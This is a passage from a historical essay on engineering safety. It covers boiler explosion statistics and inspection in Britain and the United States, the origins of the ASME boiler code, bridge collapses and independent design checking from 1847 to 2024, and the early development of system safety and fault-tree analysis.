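|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| 1850–59 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 |
| 1860–69 | 48.3 | 71.0 | 1.5 |
| 1881–85 | 38.4 | 33.0 | 0.9 |

Better records and a growing number of boilers explain part of the rise, but they don't seem to explain all of it, because deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. From about 1870 deaths fell even though steam power kept spreading, so the risk for a given amount of use must have fallen faster than the table shows.

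Explosions fell by only a fifth between the 1860s and the early 1880s, while deaths fell by more than half. Some of that difference may be because officials heard after 1882 about small explosions that had killed nobody, which would have gone unrecorded when the only inquiry was an inquest.

Bartrip offers several explanations for the fall in deaths and does not choose between them. One is that makers built better boilers. From 1865 they began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger in tension, and in the 1870s they took to drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. The holes in earlier boilers often did not line up, so workmen forced the plates into position with a steel spike, which damaged the metal.

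These improvements came from mainstream engineers, and they fit the long decline well but its start less well. Boilers lasted for decades, so most of those in use in the mid-1870s had probably been built by the older methods. The effect of better construction should therefore have appeared gradually.

Private inspection is another possible explanation for the fall in deaths, but it reached too few boilers to account for much of it on its own. Hiller estimated that independent bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, out of a national total of 100,000 to 200,000. Suppose they inspected 20 percent and those boilers never exploded, so all the deaths came from the other 80 percent. For inspection alone to cut deaths by 54 percent, the uninspected share would have had to fall to about 37 percent, so inspectors would have had to reach 63 percent of all boilers by the early 1880s. The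 Manchester association had 2,689 boilers on its books in 1874, less than 3 percent of even the lower national total.

A witness told the parliamentary committee that firms paying for inspection or insurance already cared about safety and kept their plant in good order. Their boilers would probably have exploded less often than others even without an inspector. Bartrip says that the inspecting bodies had good safety records, but he gives no explosion rates for inspected and uninspected boilers. A lower rate among inspected boilers could have reflected the owners' habits anyway. More than a century later, California's regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing which workplaces to inspect.

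Changes in the law came too late to start the decline. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation, and the inquiries under the Boiler Explosions Act began two years later. Both may have helped afterwards. Bartrip also suggests that better medical care saved some of the injured and that managers and workers became more careful.

Better construction probably did the most to make boilers safer, and inspection helped where owners accepted it. Their effects are hard to separate because inspectors such as Marten published what they learned from burst boilers, and makers could read it. Bartrip is more critical of private inspection, concluding that it never controlled explosions. He blames owners' freedom to refuse it, since the inspectors were competent.

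### Hartford and the American boilers

American factory boilers had even less supervision. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that land boilers outnumbered marine boilers by hundreds to one, but that only marine boilers had a working system of inspection. Most states had some law on boilers, but the article described these laws as amounting to almost nothing.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, brought the British model to the United States. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, explains how the company set its prices. An owner with $4,000 of cover paid 1 percent, or $40 a year, for boilers working at 80 pounds per square inch. The rate rose with the pressure to a maximum of 1.5 percent, or $60. Owners therefore paid for the extra risk of running boilers at higher pressure,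 at least until the early 1880s, when pressure stopped being an important factor in the price.

About half of boiler insurance premiums went on inspection, so customers were buying inspections as much as financial protection. Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, listed 1,685,920 defects that inspectors had found between 1906 and 1915, of which 184,240 were dangerous. The dangerous defects in 1915 included 535 fractured plates or boiler ends and 453 overloaded safety valves. Forty boilers had no pressure gauge. Fitch inferred that inspectors had probably prevented some disastrous explosions, which seems reasonable, though nobody knows how many of these boilers would have burst.

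Many other boilers exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* quotes Hartford's count for 1880 of 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the explosions, more than any other group. Fitch later found that sawmill boilers still had a high accident rate, partly because their owners looked after them badly. *Steam*, a boiler handbook, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and about the same yearly average for the previous ten years.

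ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* estimates that Americans had about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. Based on that estimate, the 1887 count comes to roughly 2 explosions per thousand boilers a year. Britain in the 1860s had 48 explosions a year among 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, or 0.24 to 0.48 per thousand. The American rate appears to have been at least four times the British rate of some twenty years earlier, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of boiler.

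Higher pressures added to the danger. A typical American boiler ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890. For a boiler of the same diameter and plate thickness, that increase multiplies the stress in the metal by 2.7.

### From Brockton to the code

Shortly before 8 a.m. on March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded in the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117. Hartford's account, reprinted in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), describes a country in shock.

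Engineers traced the failure to one of the boiler's lengthwise joints. *Lap Joint Explosions*, a later engineering paper, says that the accident drew marked attention to joints of this type. In a lap joint, the edge of one plate lies over the edge of the next, so the shell is not perfectly round. Rising pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle, bending the metal near the joint, and the metal springs back when the pressure drops. After years of this "breathing", a crack can grow under the overlap, where an inspector can't see it.

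Better inspection alone could not solve this problem. Manufacturers could avoid it by setting the plates edge to edge and riveting straps over both sides of the seam, which keeps the shell round. This butt joint cost more to make, so a careful manufacturer risked losing orders to one who kept using lap joints.

Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 and gave its construction rules the force of law. Other states could write different rules, so a boiler built for one state might be illegal in the next. In 1911 Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler-making company, proposed a uniform code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it. Invention & Technology credits the two men with creating the code and calls it the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

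The committee had seven members: Stevens, a consulting engineer; two boiler manufacturers, who knew what a workshop could build; a maker of boiler materials; two professors of engineering; and an engineer from a boiler insurance company, who knew what tended to fail. The industry had a strong voice, but the finished code did not allow its cheapest option for larger boilers. It required butt joints along any boiler shell more than 36 inches across.

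A professional society could not make anyone obey its code, so it relied on states and cities to adopt it. States also had to find the boilers. California, for example, came to require owners to report each boiler's location every year and to prepare it for inspection on 14 days' notice, though it exempted boilers used only for farming. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board so that a boiler approved by one state's inspector could be sold in other states without being approved again.

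The code's effect on explosions is harder to establish than its origins. The national counts for 1880, 1887 and 1905 all predate it, so they can serve only as a baseline. Fitch, writing about a year after the code was published, could report an early improvement only for locomotives, which came under separate federal rules. Railway companies mostly did not insure their locomotive boilers, which had exploded often. The Interstate Commerce Commission then required its approval for their design, construction and inspection, and within a few years explosions had noticeably decreased.

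### Leveson's comparison of Britain and the United States

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson used this history to argue for higher standards in software that controls dangerous machines. Her essay, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), begins with James Watt, who opposed high-pressure steam because he expected boilers to explode. Watt was a mainstream engineer and was right about the hazard. He also sold low-pressure engines, and his competitor Richard Trevithick accused him of exaggerating the accidents. Watt's campaign slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England but did not stop it.

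Leveson argues that engineers then improved the engine much faster than the boiler. They added safety valves and fusible plugs without fully understanding why boilers burst, and they assumed that operators would be careful and well trained. When boilers exploded, people usually blamed the operator or owner, rarely the designer. She writes that Britain "finally enforced" high standards late in the nineteenth century and that explosions fell dramatically. She notes that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. She takes her account of this period from Burke, the historian who credited Congress with making steamboats safer.

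Boiler explosions killed an unusually large number of people in the United States in 1905. Besides the 58 deaths at Brockton, *List of boiler explosions* records 66 on the warship USS *Bennington* that July. If the total of 383 includes both accidents, the remaining explosions killed 259 people, the same number Hartford counted for 1880. That is still more than eighteen times the British figure. The United States had more industry by then, but it is very unlikely to have had eighteen times as many boilers.

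The gap was therefore real, but Leveson's explanation for it conflicts with Bartrip's evidence. British deaths had been falling for about twelve years when Parliament passed the 1882 Act, which enforced no standard of construction or operation. An 1890 law only extended the inquiries to more kinds of boiler. If anyone enforced standards in Britain, it was insurers, whose only sanction was to drop a client, and customers, who could choose a better-built boiler.

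Private inspection alone doesn't explain the contrast either, because Americans had it too from 1866. Fitch blamed the extraordinary growth of American industry and a national habit of hurrying, which affected how Americans built, installed and ran boilers. Britain also had an official inquiry system, which the United States lacked for factory boilers. A comparison of two countries in one year cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

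This history supports a weaker version of Leveson's point about shared standards. American boiler makers had no common rules in 1905. Lap joints show why they needed them, since neither an inspector nor a customer could easily see the danger. Leveson also warned that manufacturers who help to draft a standard may weaken it. The ASME committee shows that this is not inevitable, perhaps because its members included an insurer and two professors.

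### Who did the work on land boilers

Safety specialists identified most of the causes of boiler failures. Marten's tables showed that corrosion and bad construction caused far more British explosions than low water did, and Fairbairn's experiments showed why long tubes collapsed. Fairbairn counts as a safety specialist in that work, though he had learned about boilers by making them.

Mainstream engineers supplied most of the remedies, including mild steel, drilled rivet holes and the Lancashire boiler, which Fairbairn designed as a manufacturer. His strengthening rings are an exception, since they came directly from his safety research. Unlike Evans's guard on the steamboats, they needed no attention from the operator and did not interfere with anyone's work.

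Private inspectors checked the boilers. They were independent of the makers but less independent of the owners, who paid them, could refuse to shut down a boiler for examination and could ignore the report.

British owners and makers adopted better boilers mainly through custom and insurance, with very little compulsion. In the United States, a boiler manufacturer proposed common rules and a mixed committee wrote them, but makers who preferred cheaper joints had to follow them only in states that made them law.

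## Bridges: designers, independent checkers and inspectors, 1847 to 2026

Bache's group in Philadelphia could burst boilers in a quarry to learn why they failed. Bridge designers can rarely do the same, because most large bridges are one of a kind and the first full-scale test is the bridge itself. They have therefore relied heavily on designs that worked before. Between 1847 and 1970 this habit contributed to several famous collapses, often after an official or an outside engineer had looked at the plans and doubted them.

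After 1970, Britain began requiring a second firm to repeat the calculations for major bridges. In the United States, a different kind of collapse had already led Congress to require regular inspection of bridges in use.

### Why familiar designs fail

In 1977 the engineer Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker, published a study of 143 structural accidents. As the forensic engineer Brady recounts, they found a pattern in five well-known failures, each involving a form of bridge that engineers thought they understood:

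| Year | Bridge | What designers had treated as minor |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | sideways buckling of iron girders |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | buckling of members in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | motion caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | buckling of thin steel plates |

Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers had followed the accepted method and provided the strength it prescribed. They attributed the accidents to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in the early, small bridges became decisive as designers made the same form longer or lighter.

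A steel column shows how this can happen. A short column fails when the steel itself gives way, at about 33,000 pounds per square inch for ordinary mild steel. A long, thin one bows sideways first. For an ideal column the stress at which this happens is:

buckling stress = π² × stiffness of steel ÷ slenderness²

The stiffness of steel is about 29 million pounds per square inch, and slenderness is the column's length divided by a measure of its thickness. At a slenderness of 60, the buckling stress is about 79,500 pounds per square inch. The steel would yield long before that, so the designer can ignore buckling. If the designer doubles the length and keeps the same cross-section, the buckling stress drops to a quarter, about 19,900, and the column buckles before the steel yields. A designer still using the rule for short columns would overestimate the longer column's strength by about two-thirds.

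Sibly and Walker thought that engineers gradually forgot why a method worked and where it stopped working. After a run of successes, a designer "simply extended the design method once too often". Their evidence is a collection of accidents, which can show how bridges fail but not how often.

### The Dee and the Tay

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the Dee had cast-iron girders about 95 feet long. Cast iron is much weaker in tension than in compression, so designers put most of the metal along the bottom edge of a girder, where the load stretches it. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the ratio of the bottom flange to the top one was 16 to 3. Stephenson also fitted wrought-iron ties as a reserve of strength, but they pulled at an angle, which squeezed the girder lengthwise and put extra compression on the slim top flange.

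In May 1847 workers added five inches of ballast to the deck, partly to protect the timber from locomotive sparks. The bridge gave way under the next train, killing five people. An inquest and then a royal commission on iron railway bridges followed, and engineers stopped building girders of this type. The most likely explanation, that the top flange buckled sideways, came from much later analysis.

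A government inspector had passed the bridge in 1846. He disliked trussed cast-iron girders but virtually admitted that he approved this bridge because so many others of the type seemed to be standing up well, according to a historian cited by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004).

The Tay Bridge fits the theory less well, since none of its spans was longer than spans engineers had already built elsewhere. During a storm in December 1879, its highest girders fell into the river with a train carrying 75 people. The court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing and fastenings. Thomas Bouch, the designer, had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of the force the bridge may have faced that night. The court's president also called the bridge badly built and badly maintained, and a later study of photographs of the wreckage found signs of metal fatigue. So wind had been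 neglected, as Sibly and Walker said, but careless work probably mattered as much as scale.

Bouch lost the commission for the next major bridge on the line, across the Forth. Its new designers, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, built a massive cantilever bridge, in which arms extend from each pier and support a shorter span between them. Engineers around the world copied the design.

### Quebec and the check that Cooper refused

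The Quebec Bridge was to be the longest cantilever in the world. Theodore Cooper, a leading American bridge engineer, supervised the design from New York, while the Phoenix Bridge Company in Pennsylvania drew the details and built the steelwork. In 1900 Cooper lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. Nobody recalculated the weight of the longer bridge, and by the time someone noticed, the company had already made much of the steel. The anchor arm, the part that ran back from the main pier to the shore, weighed 17.3 million pounds, 30 percent more than the assumed 13.3 million.

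Cooper accepted the extra load even though he had already set unusually high stress limits. He allowed up to 24,000 pounds per square inch in extreme conditions, before a deduction for slender members. The builders of the replacement bridge worked to a limit of 14,000.

Robert Douglas, a bridge engineer in the Canadian government's railway department, questioned Cooper's limits. His superior, Collingwood Schreiber, proposed hiring another consultant to check Cooper's work and have the final say. Cooper objected that this would make him "a subordinate", and Schreiber withdrew the idea. The government still had to sign the plans, but everyone treated its signature as a formality.

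In the summer of 1907 workers noticed that the most heavily compressed members were bending. One bend grew from three-quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches in less than two weeks. Several engineers insisted that the steel had left the factory bent, and some labourers were worried enough to stay home. Norman McLure, Cooper's young inspector on the site, went to New York to see him. On August 29 Cooper telegraphed the Phoenix office to put no more load on the bridge. The company's managers met late that afternoon and decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at about the time their meeting ended, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

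Three civil engineers formed the royal commission. They tested the suspected cause by having one-third-scale models of the failed members loaded until they broke. In the tests, the rivets in the latticework that held each member together sheared, and the member immediately buckled. The commissioners also concluded that nobody yet knew enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, though it could be made safe with much more metal. The government took over the second bridge, and its designers gave the critical member 1,941 square inches of steel instead of 842.

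The Quebec commission found ordinary mistakes as well as a gap in knowledge. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, examined 23 major structural accidents and found that human error of some kind was the dominant cause. A competent second engineer would probably have caught the wrong weight at Quebec, even without understanding the columns better than Cooper did.

### Tacoma Narrows in numbers

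By the 1930s the leading designers of suspension bridges wanted slender decks, partly for appearance. Leon Moisseiff's bridge at Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, had a main span 2,800 feet long and 39 feet wide. Its ratio of length to width, 72 to 1, was more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge.

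Moisseiff did have a precedent for the deck's shallowness, because the New York deck was about as shallow for its length. But it was also wide and very heavy, which made it hard for the wind to move. Its good record was therefore little evidence of how a shallow, narrow and light deck would behave.

The bridge collapsed in November 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around itself, and the air pushed it further on each swing. When the wind adds more energy per swing than the structure loses to friction, the motion grows until something breaks. The steady pressure of a wind at that speed is only about 4.5 pounds per square foot on a flat surface, too little to bring down a sound bridge.

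Earlier engineers had known that wind could do this to a suspension bridge. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied previous collapses and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables to keep his decks still. These measures worked so well that his successors forgot the danger and came to see the stays as redundant. Engineers also had recent warnings, since several suspension bridges of the 1930s moved in the wind, one almost destructively.

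A federal lending agency hired T. L. Condron to examine the Tacoma plans in 1938. He thought the deck was too narrow and suggested widening it, but eventually gave way because of Moisseiff's reputation. Reviewers also had doubts about the Dee and Quebec bridges, but all three projects went ahead because people trusted past successes or a famous name.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had moved in the wind from the day it opened, so the University of Washington engineer F. B. Farquharson was already testing models of the bridge when it fell in 1940. The federal government then appointed a board of two bridge engineers, Othmar Ammann and Glenn Woodruff, and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. The board found that the design had followed the accepted practice of the time. Research on how wind affects long bridges grew quickly afterwards, and the replacement bridge had deep stiffening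 trusses.

### The box girders

A box girder is a hollow beam made of thin steel plates stiffened by ribs. It is light for its strength, and in the 1960s engineers used it for longer and longer spans. Thin plates tend to buckle under compression, and welding makes this worse by leaving them slightly bent and already under stress. According to *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018), designers often applied old codes to these bridges without updating the codes for the new scale and proportions.

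Between 1969 and 1973 five such bridges failed during construction, in Austria, Wales, Australia, West Germany and East Germany. Engineers Ireland puts the death toll at 56. East Germany kept its failure secret, and the other four came so close together that there was little time to learn from one before the next.

The worst collapse was at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. Its consultants, Freeman, Fox & Partners, were also working on the bridge at Milford Haven, which fell in June 1970 and killed four people. The firm called the Milford Haven collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event, but still strengthened the Melbourne bridge.

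The contractor in Melbourne built each span as two half-width pieces and lifted them 50 metres into place. On one span the halves were out of line by 115 millimetres, so workers put 51 tonnes of concrete blocks on one of them to close the gap. The upper plate buckled. A month later they tried to flatten the plate by removing bolts from a joint, which relieved the stress there but left less steel to carry the load. When they had taken out 37 bolts, the rest sheared and the span fell, killing 35 people.

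### The thirty-year interval

The five failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker wondered whether a communication gap between generations of engineers explained the spacing, but offered the interval only as "a point for discussion".

In 1993 Petroski suggested that another major failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No completed bridge of that type fell. He then argued that two footbridges counted as the predicted failure, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which opened in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in 2000. Both swayed so badly that the authorities closed them, though neither collapsed.

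The footbridges do support the mechanism. Walkers push slightly from side to side as well as down, and designers had ignored the sideways push because it had not caused trouble before. These long, light bridges naturally swayed at a rhythm close to that of people walking. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

The interval is much weaker evidence. The list counts two bridges that swayed along with five that fell, which loosens the test after the prediction had failed. It also leaves out large disasters with other causes, such as a 1967 collapse in the United States that killed 46 people. With so few events and so much freedom in choosing them, an even spacing could easily be chance.

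The communication gap is a problem whether or not it lasts thirty years. Britain has had a Standing Committee on Structural Safety since March 1976. In the 1980s it discussed issues including corrosion of steel tendons in concrete and competition over engineers' fees.

### The Merrison Committee

In November 1970 the environment secretary, Peter Walker, announced an inquiry into large box-girder bridges. Hansard (1970), the record of Parliament, shows that he wanted a distinguished scientist as chair and three authorities on bridge design, research and fabrication. Alec Merrison, a physicist, became the chair. In *Learning from history*, Ian Firth, a bridge engineer and former president of the Institution of Structural Engineers, writes that the inquiry's members were among Britain's most respected civil and structural engineers.

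The committee delivered interim design rules by July 1971. The government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed work on 61 others while engineers reassessed them. The committee's final report, in 1973, added detailed rules on design and workmanship. It also recommended four procedures for every major bridge:

- an independent check of the permanent design
- an independent check of the contractor's method of erection and any temporary structures
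- a clear division of responsibility between the engineer and the contractor
- enough qualified supervisors on site from both the engineer and the contractor

The second procedure dealt with the recent collapses, which had all happened during construction. At West Gate, an outsider checking the erection method might have objected to the concrete blocks or to unbolting a loaded span.

The reassessment also provides a rare count of how many existing designs fell short. By March 1972, engineers had finished assessing 35 of the restricted bridges (Hansard, 1972). Twenty complied with the new rules and 15, or 43 percent, needed strengthening. By December, 56 bridges were fully open and 19 were still waiting for strengthening work to finish (Hansard, 1972). Those 19 and the six strengthened by March bring the number that had fallen short to at least 25 of the 75.

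These figures show that competent firms had built many bridges that did not meet the best current understanding of thin plates. They do not mean that a third of the bridges would have collapsed. Walker described the risk to bridges in service as "very slight", and the new rules were stricter than the ones the designers had used. The reassessments were not independent, since Hansard (1971) records that the office that had designed each bridge carried them out, with extra help where needed. The committee's research revealed the shortfalls, and a second engineer using the old codes would have approved most of the same designs.

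Articles in *The Guardian* attacked the new rules in 1972, citing research at Imperial College London, but the college issued a statement supporting the rules.

### How independent checks work

British practice now varies with the difficulty of the structure. National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), an edition that the agency has since replaced, divides structures into four categories:

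| Category | Who checks the design |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 2 | a separate team, which may be in the same organisation |
| 3 | a separate organisation, which the designer proposes and the approving authority accepts |

Category 3 covers the most complex bridges. *Adding confidence and reducing risk* (Firth, 2007) lists suspension bridges, moving bridges and most spans over 50 metres as examples. The builder may not start work until the authority has accepted the certificates. The authority does not review the detailed calculations, so it relies a good deal on the checker.

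The checkers must do their own analysis without seeing the designer's calculations. Firth explains why with the example of a tall mast held up by steel cables. A mistake in the designer's spreadsheet made every cable three metres too long. A reviewer read the spreadsheet, thought the method looked right and missed the error. If the reviewer had calculated the lengths from scratch, the two answers would almost certainly have differed.

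Suppose a designer makes a certain mistake in 1 design out of 100, and a checker working independently would make it equally often. They will both make it in the same design about once in 10,000 designs. If the checker reuses the designer's spreadsheet, the figure stays close to 1 in 100. Independence matters for the same reason in software verification.

The calculation assumes that the two engineers' mistakes are unrelated, which is not true when the whole profession shares a false belief. At Tacoma Narrows, a second designer using the standard theory would have reached much the same answer as Moisseiff. Separate checking is therefore good at catching slips but much worse at catching problems that nobody yet understands.

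Firth says that independently checked designs very rarely cause serious problems and that most failures from poor design involve unchecked designs. He gives no figures, and he has checked bridges professionally, so he has some interest in the conclusion. Better data may be hard to find, partly because successful checks leave little public record. Usually the designer or checker corrects the mistake and the project carries on. The case for checking major bridges is still strong, since Firth estimates that it adds less than half a percent to the construction cost of large projects.

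Checked structures sometimes fail. In 1994, a passenger walkway at the port of Ramsgate, England, collapsed and killed six people. A court fined the checker half as much as the designer and builder.

Germany goes further than Britain in separating checkers from designers. States license engineers to review structural designs, and *Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022) describes the reviewer as a trustee of the public administration. Candidates in Brandenburg take written and oral examinations after a review of their careers, according to FIM-Portal, a catalogue of government services. In Schleswig-Holstein, licensed reviewers may act as checkers only when the building authority assigns them a job, so a designer cannot propose a favoured firm, as a British designer can for a Category 3 check. In both countries the checkers are practising engineers who may also design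 other structures.

### The Florida footbridge

On March 15, 2018, a concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road and killed six people. Contractors had moved the main span into place five days earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had overestimated the strength of a critical joint and underestimated the load on it.

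Florida required an independent review for a bridge this complex, and FIGG hired the engineering firm Louis Berger. The NTSB found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for such reviews. The firm's engineers also analysed only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction, and the span fell during one of those stages. British engineers had learned to check construction stages separately more than forty years earlier.

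Cracks near the joint were a last warning, as the bending steel had been at Quebec. FIGG's engineers met the other parties on the morning of the collapse and told them the cracks were not a safety concern. Workers began to retighten steel rods inside the cracked member, following a plan that no independent engineer had reviewed, while traffic still passed underneath.

A separate company did the check, but it was a check in name only, because the company lacked the necessary competence and its review was too narrow. Firth draws a similar lesson from the accident, stressing competence and scrutiny on site as well as independent review of the design. The designer also chose and paid the reviewer, which gives a reviewer little reason to insist on a longer and more expensive job.

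### Inspecting bridges already in use

Design checks end when a bridge opens, but its steel can still rust and the riverbed can still shift. The Silver Bridge carried a main road over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. On December 15, 1967, it collapsed in heavy traffic and killed 46 people. Its deck hung from chains of steel bars, with only two bars side by side in each link. A tiny flaw in one bar had grown over four decades until the bar snapped. The other bar could not hold the joint together, and the whole bridge fell.

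Congress ordered national inspection standards in 1968. Since 1971 federal rules have set qualifications for inspectors and required most bridges on the main road network to be inspected at least every two years. Congress later extended the system to bridges on all public roads. Regular inspection would probably not have saved the Silver Bridge, since the crack was inside a joint and the NTSB found that no method of the time could have revealed it without taking the joint apart. The law was mainly useful against other kinds of decay.

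In 1983, part of the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut fell and killed three people. Road crews had paved over its drains ten years earlier, and water and dirt had corroded the hangers that held up the span. The NTSB blamed the state's deficient inspection and maintenance.

In 1987 a flood scoured away the riverbed under a pier of the Schoharie Creek Bridge in New York, and the bridge collapsed, killing ten people. Heavy stones should have protected the pier. According to UNC Charlotte, a state employee who was not an engineer had looked at the site from the shore and deleted new stones from a 1980 repair contract. The federal government then required underwater inspections and closer inspection of steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge.

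Inspectors may also fail to notice that a bridge was too weak from the beginning. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis stood for forty years before it collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. Some of the steel plates that joined its beams were half an inch thick and should have been an inch. Inspectors looked mainly for rust and cracks and had little reason to recalculate the original design. An independent design check in the 1960s might have found the error easily.

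### The risk nobody assessed in Baltimore

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew. It had opened in 1977, when the ships using the port were much smaller, and had survived being hit by one of them in 1980.

American highway officials had published a method for estimating this danger in 1991. In simplified form, it is:

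collapses per year = ship passages × chance a ship goes off course × chance it then hits the bridge × chance the bridge falls

The guideline for an essential bridge is an annual risk of collapse from ship strikes of no more than 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that Maryland's transportation authority had never calculated this risk for the Key Bridge. The NTSB's investigators did, and the result was almost 30 times the guideline, or roughly one collapse in 340 years. The board asked the owners of 68 other bridges to make the same calculation. That November it found that the lack of protection against ships had contributed to the collapse, and that calculating the risk could have led the authority to add protection.

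This is close to the pattern Sibly and Walker described, except that the bridge stayed the same while ships grew, turning a danger that was minor in 1977 into a major one. Routine inspections did not address this danger because they assessed the bridge's condition. Federal rules from the 1990s required designers of new bridges to consider ship collisions, but for older bridges the assessment was only recommended.

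### Dividing the credit for bridges

Temporary commissions and university laboratories did most of the diagnosis of bridge failures. Under the main-job rule, their members were safety specialists while they investigated, though many had spent their careers designing bridges. Working designers often saw the warnings first, as at Quebec and when bridge decks moved in the wind in the 1930s, but failed to act on them in time. In the United States, a permanent body, the NTSB, has done much of the diagnosis since the Silver Bridge collapsed.

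Mainstream designers and safety specialists both supplied remedies after bridge failures. Designers used more steel in the second Quebec bridge and trusses in the second Tacoma bridge. The Merrison Committee wrote its own design rules from new research, a larger contribution than safety specialists had made to boiler design.

Checkers needed the skills of mainstream engineers throughout this period, since only someone who can design a bridge can redo the calculations for one. They also needed authority. The reviewers who doubted the Dee, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges either deferred to the designer or lacked the power to overrule him. The British and German systems work better mainly because construction cannot proceed without the checker's approval. Florida also required approval, but this gave little protection when the reviewer was unqualified.

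Governments did most to spread these practices. In Britain the state was the client for the main roads, so it could require checking, and in the United States Congress made inspection compulsory. Maryland did not carry out the ship-collision assessment, which was optional.

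## The rise of safety engineering as a separate profession, 1950s to 2003

Boiler and bridge engineers mostly learned of a danger when something burst or fell down, and aircraft designers worked in much the same way until the 1940s. They built the best aeroplane they could, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the problem and flew again. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, calls this "fly-fix-fly" and says it worked best with low, slow aircraft. People were unwilling to rely on this method for nuclear weapons.

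The American military developed an alternative, called system safety, for its missiles. Staff assigned to the job start looking for hazards while the design is still on paper, before anything has failed, and track them until the system goes out of service. NASA adopted the method after a fatal fire in 1967. The later history of NASA and of two Navy programmes shows that the results depend heavily on where safety staff are placed in the organisation and what they are allowed to stop.

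### Missiles with no pilot to blame

Nobody had the specific job of keeping the first American intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, from blowing up. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) explains that each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of their own component, and problems between components went unnoticed. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within eighteen months of entering service.

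The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced many of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management.

Making each part more reliable does not prevent this kind of accident, because parts can all work as specified and still cause a disaster together. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a later example. Engineers knew that its touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. The false signal probably caused the software to shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Greater reliability can also make a system less safe. A tank built to burst only at a much higher pressure will fail less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts.

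Atlas counts against simply making safety every engineer's responsibility, because that arrangement failed there. But large liquid-fuelled rockets were new and dangerous, and the Air Force would probably have lost some under any arrangement. The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. Because Minuteman burned solid rather than liquid fuel, comparing its record with that of Atlas would not show how much the safety programme achieved.

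### How a fault tree works

The fault tree is the best-known method to come out of Minuteman. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, with developing it for the Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the missile's launch control system. Boeing then applied the method to the missile itself, and dates the method to 1962.

An analyst starts with the event to be avoided, such as a launch that nobody ordered, and works backwards to its possible direct causes, then to the possible causes of each of those. If several failures must happen together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

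Suppose a fuel line has two valves in a row, so fuel leaks into the silo only if both fail to close. Each valve fails once in 1,000 uses. Dirt in the fuel also jams both valves together once in 100,000 uses.

both valves fail separately = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

fuel leaks = 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011

Dirt jamming both valves accounts for about 91 percent of the risk of a leak. Making each valve ten times more reliable would therefore reduce that risk by only about 9 percent, while halving the chance of dirt jamming them would reduce it by about 45 percent. Adding a third valve would barely help if the same dirt could jam it.

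An analyst who didn't consider dirt as a cause of leaks would put the chance of a leak at one in a million, when it is actually eleven in a million. Engineers who check a bridge design likewise overlook a cause of failure when they share the designer's mistaken theory.

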